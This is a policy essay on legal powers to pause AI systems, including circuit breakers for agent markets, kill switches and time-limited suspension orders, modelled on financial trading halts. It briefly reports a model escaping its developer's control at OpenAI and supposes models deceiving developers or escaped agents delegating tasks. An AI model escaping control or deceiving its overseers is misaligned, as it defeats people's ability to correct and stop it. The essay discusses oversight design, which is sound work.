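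The market would have automatic circuit breakers. They might respond to a sudden rise in transactions between agents, to one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or to a jump in how fast agents create new tools. At first the system would raise the cost of transactions or limit how often the fastest agents could act. In the worst case it would pause all non-essential activity.

Tomašev and colleagues give no thresholds, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose agents normally make 2,000 purchases a minute. The operator might charge an extra fee above 6,000, slow the busiest agents above 10,000 and pause the market above 20,000. A mistaken fee does little harm, so the operator can set the first step fairly close to normal activity. China had no such mild step in 2016, when a 5 per cent fall stopped all trading.

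*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, directly compares its proposed circuit breakers to those in stock markets. In its hypothetical example, AI agents shop for insurance or energy on behalf of consumers. One seller's small price cut attracts many agents at once. The seller raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which does the same. An operator that measured how many agents were switching at once could slow or pause them. The paper also suggests a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which would give people time to react without a halt.

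These designs end differently from the stock-market version. A 15-minute trading halt ends on schedule, whereas Tomašev and colleagues would resume full operation only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. That makes sense for an unexplained fault, but an operator that never found an explanation could keep the market closed indefinitely, much as Nasdaq does with a follow-on halt.

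Reid and colleagues would also keep the thresholds secret for breakers on shared resources, such as a common pool of computing credits, so that agents could not game them. An agent that knew the limit could stay just below it, or hurry to act before others reached it. But with secret thresholds, a company whose agents are stopped cannot check whether the operator followed its own rule. The operator could perhaps give the thresholds to an auditor in advance and publish them after each halt.

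Breakers like these need an operator that controls the whole market, and the open internet has no such operator. They also respond to unusual activity, which is only a rough sign of danger. The model that escaped at OpenAI in September was looking up the answer to a single question, which would hardly have changed a count of transactions.

### Who gives the order and who carries it out

American exchanges share a system for announcing halts, yet the Chicago Mercantile Exchange still had to rely on a telephone call in March 2020. AI has no such system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), published by a Georgetown University research centre, explains that someone could interrupt an AI system at several levels, including its chips, software and network connections. At each level, an organisation other than the developer may have technical control.

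An official would therefore have to find the source of an incident, choose the least disruptive measure that would stop it, reach whoever controlled that measure and check that it had worked. Officials could prepare for most of this by keeping a contact list and holding drills.

Developers can usually act fastest and know most about their systems, but they also lose money for as long as a halt lasts. Financial law handles a similar conflict by dividing the power to halt trading. Exchanges impose brief halts, and the SEC can suspend trading in a share for ten days but needs a hearing to suspend it for longer. For AI, a developer could stop a system on its own initiative, a named official could order a stop of up to ten business days, and only a judge could extend that order.

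### What a stop achieves if other systems keep running

When the SEC suspends trading in a manipulated share, brokers cannot sell that share to new victims. An order against one AI model is as effective only if the danger is specific to that model. The danger in June apparently was not, since rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them. If only Mythos had had the dangerous ability, stopping Mythos would have kept that ability from attackers until a rival caught up.

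Copies are harder to stop. Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it, and an order to the developer does not stop those other users. Officials could ask hosting companies to remove the model, but they could not reach every private machine. An escaped agent would be hard to stop for similar reasons. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that it might take a combination of broad measures, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that someone would also have to track the tasks the agent had delegated to other agents.

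A country acting alone may also leave foreign systems running. In September 2026, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports the objection that Britain would remain exposed to systems built in the United States. This objection is weaker in the United States, where an order could reach several of the leading developers, but it would apply there too if Chinese companies caught up.

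A stop also affects people who rely on the model. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, but they could still use Anthropic's older models. The bank holiday did more harm because every bank was closed, and the Treasury soon had to make exceptions for urgent needs. An order to pause an AI model could also include exceptions, such as letting a hospital keep using the model to read scans. Or it could restrict only one dangerous function and have requests for it sent to an older model, as Fable's safeguards now do with requests they block.

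### Whether developers would rush

Traders may sell early when they expect a halt, and AI developers might similarly speed up training or release a model before an expected pause. There is no direct evidence yet that developers would do this. The financial models suggest that their incentive would depend heavily on the length of the pause.

If a training run takes 90 days, a ten-day pause makes it 11 per cent longer, which gives a company little reason to skip safety tests to avoid the delay. A six-month pause would triple the time to 270 days, so a company that expected one would have a strong reason to start early. It might also release a model before it was ready, hoping that officials would hesitate to take it away from millions of customers.

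A long debate in Congress would give developers time to rush ahead of a pause, which a summary order would largely prevent. A published threshold would also tempt them to train a model just below it. These are reasons to keep an emergency power short and to phase in longer restrictions by model size or ability, so that less depends on any single date or threshold.

Concealment is probably a greater risk than rushing. Traders cannot hide a fall in the S&P 500, but a developer is often the first to know about its own incidents. If every report could lead to a shutdown, staff would have reason to investigate less thoroughly or describe incidents more mildly. Congress could reduce that incentive by promising narrower orders to companies that report promptly and penalising those that do not.

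### Is ten days long enough?

Three halts from 2026 have known lengths, and all of them ended close to ten business days:

| Halt | Length | What remained unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Government controls on Fable and Mythos | 12 to 30 June, lifted on the 11th business day | Anthropic was still working to restore foreign partners' access to Mythos |
| OpenAI's pause, announced in August | Two weeks, about ten business days | The largest planned training run stayed on hold |
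| OpenAI's September pause | 20 September to 1 October, ended on the ninth business day | OpenAI abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train another |

Three cases are weak evidence for a ten-day limit, and OpenAI decided for itself when two of them should end. Engineers also knew roughly what had gone wrong in each case. It could take far longer to find out why a model was deceiving its developers, or to retrain it and check that the deception had stopped. The SEC thought it might need 180 days to prove a share manipulation, even though its investigators have trading records that people can read.

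A time limit also relies on something improving before it expires. Buyers may return after a trading halt, and a false rumour may fade. A model's abilities stay the same unless someone changes the model or its safeguards. If officials must let a dangerous system restart because the limit has expired, the limit could cause the harm the power was meant to prevent.

But the ten-day limit need only apply to stops ordered without a hearing, as it does for the SEC. An AI law could let a judge extend a stop for, say, 60 days if officials showed that a serious danger remained. The first ten days would give officials time to gather evidence and the company time to answer it.

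A full hearing on a complex model could not finish in ten days, so the judge would first have to make a provisional decision on incomplete evidence, which is a real weakness. But the judge would hear from the company and could set a date for the full hearing. An official who renews an order alone hears only one side and has no deadline for proving the case.

### Renewal, review and reopening

For AI, the Supreme Court's rule against renewing a suspension over the same circumstances would need a more precise definition of "the same circumstances." Every model will probably have some jailbreaks, so an official who could treat each one as a new circumstance might keep a model suspended for years. The law should treat different ways of reaching the same ability as the same circumstances. A new order would require a different ability or a different kind of failure.

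Other bodies could still keep a system stopped after a federal order expires, as Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange do with trading when an SEC suspension ends. Feldgoise and colleagues cite kill-switch proposals from both California's governor and members of Congress, so a company might face a state order on the day a federal one ended. Congress could forbid state and federal agencies to stop a system again over the same facts. It would be harder to bind a cloud provider, which might refuse to host a risky model for its own reasons, but the law could at least bar officials from asking a provider to refuse.

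Review of an order to pause an AI system has to be much faster than in finance, where Nano Magic waited more than four years for a ruling on a ten-day trading suspension. Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, because a public description of a jailbreak would help attackers. A judge could hear that part in private with the AI company's lawyers present and publish the rest.

The company should know in advance what test it must meet for reopening. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means reaching users or uses not covered by the license. Anthropic could not have worked out from a general reference to risk how much its new classifier had to block. The test should concern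 only the problem that caused the stop, because officials could otherwise use it to demand unrelated concessions.

### A ten-day order applied to June 2026

An invented order shows how these terms could fit together:

| Part | Term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Officials find that a named system gives users a dangerous ability that they could not get from other available systems, or that its developer cannot control it |
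| Decider | The Commerce Secretary signs the order and attaches reasons and a written opinion from the government's AI testing centre |
| Scope | The order stops the dangerous function, or the whole model if the company cannot separate the two; it lists exceptions for essential users |
| Expiry | 11:59 p.m. on the tenth business day after the company receives the order |
| Renewal | None on the same facts, and no follow-on halt by another public body; a judge may extend the stop after a hearing |
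| Review | The company or a seriously affected user can go to a judge, who must rule within three business days or the order lapses |
| Reopening | The order ends early if the testing centre confirms that a fix blocks the described behaviour in at least 99 per cent of a set of test attempts |

The trigger has two branches because the dispute over Fable concerned an ability, while OpenAI's September escape was a failure of control. Under this order, the events of June might have gone as follows:

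| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the order would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 June | A directive without details arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic switched off both models | Officials give written reasons and compare Fable with other models |
| Monday 15 June, day 1 | Anthropic met Commerce officials | Anthropic asks a judge to lift the order |
| Thursday 18 June, day 4 | Both models remained off | The judge rules by the end of the day |
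| Friday 19 June | Public holiday | The day does not count |
| Monday 22 June, day 5 | Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended | If the order survived, officials ask for a longer stop or prepare for it to end |
| Friday 26 June, day 9 | The government let some American organisations use Mythos | The testing centre checks any fix that is ready |
| Monday 29 June, day 10 | Controls on Fable continued | The order expires at 11:59 p.m. |
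| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifted the controls | No order remains, unless a judge has extended it |
| Wednesday 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable | |

The time limit alone would have made little difference, since it would have expired only a day before the government lifted the actual controls. The requirement to give reasons could have mattered much more. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, officials could not truthfully have found that Fable gave users an ability they could not get elsewhere. They might never have issued the order, or a judge might have lifted it on 18 June, twelve days before the controls ended.

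Mythos might have stayed on throughout, because the jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards. Officials may have worried more about Mythos reaching the wrong people, but they would have needed to make a separate finding and support it.

A published order would also have kept the public better informed. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) corrected a briefing that wrongly reported Fable's return around 18 or 19 June. An order with a known end date and public notice of any change would have made that mistake easier to avoid.

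A firm limit would look worse if the government had been right about a serious danger. Anthropic trained its new classifier during roughly two weeks of work with officials. With a restart guaranteed on 30 June, the company might have worked less urgently or cooperated less. If the fix had not been ready by day ten, Fable would have returned with its old safeguards unless officials had persuaded a judge by then to extend the pause.

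### The case against any such power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The invented order specifies all three, but someone who distrusts the government will doubt that officials would follow it.

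Anthropic's history with the government gives that doubt some support. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that negotiations with the Pentagon collapsed in February 2026. President Trump banned federal use of the company's Claude models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In March a judge blocked the ban, calling it "First Amendment retaliation" (punishment for protected speech). An appeals court sided with the military in April. Two months later, the same administration forced Anthropic's best models offline without publishing its reasons.

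This history does not prove that the June directive was retaliation. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A new OpenAI model had a limited release on the day the government partly restored Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Officials may have been worried about powerful models in general, but without written reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the directive was a security decision or retaliation.

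Even if a pause could last only ten days, an official might get concessions from a company just by mentioning the power. A pause during a product launch or a share sale could cost the company far more than ten days of revenue.

Rejecting every such power would still leave the government with broader ones, including the export controls it used in June. A new law would improve on these only if it also barred officials from using them, or other general powers, for the same purpose. Otherwise the ten-day power would just be another option, and officials could choose whichever law had the weakest limits.

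### The case for narrow powers

Supporters of narrow powers would restrict officials to the smallest measure likely to work, such as blocking an account or disabling one function. Officials can use a small measure sooner because a mistake does less harm. They may hesitate for hours before cutting off millions of people, and the delay could matter more than the strength of the eventual order. The AI Kill Switch Act partly reflects this approach. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, it would require companies to be able to throttle their systems as well as shut them down.

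Narrow measures work only if someone knows where the problem is. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a person misusing a commercial model, whom a company might block by IP address, with an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge. Closing a few accounts would not stop the agent, so officials would need broader powers in reserve. The order's requirement to stop only what is necessary would limit how often they used those powers.

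### Why short pauses might not meet the danger

Many people want much more than an emergency stop. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused, and six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. On this view, the danger comes from steady progress across the whole industry, so stopping one model for ten days would barely reduce it.

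The argument is stronger still if one mistake could be irreversible. Suppose pausing a model for another month would cost $2 billion, while a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The extra month would be worthwhile if it prevented even a one-in-5,000 chance of the catastrophe. On those figures, a law that lets the model restart whenever officials fail to prove their case seems reckless.

The same calculation could justify keeping almost any system off forever if an official only had to assert that the chance was one in 5,000, so someone independent has to test the estimate. Congress could account for the unequal losses by letting a judge extend a stop on weaker evidence when the possible harm is irreversible. Officials would still have to explain why the particular system was dangerous and why a longer stop would help.

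Even an extended order against one company would not slow the next model at another. If AI progress itself is the danger, slowing it would take a law on training, and probably agreements with other countries. A ten-day stop might give Congress time to begin that work, as the bank holiday did in 1933. If officials tried to slow the whole industry with one emergency order after another, they would be repeating what the SEC did when it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin again and again.
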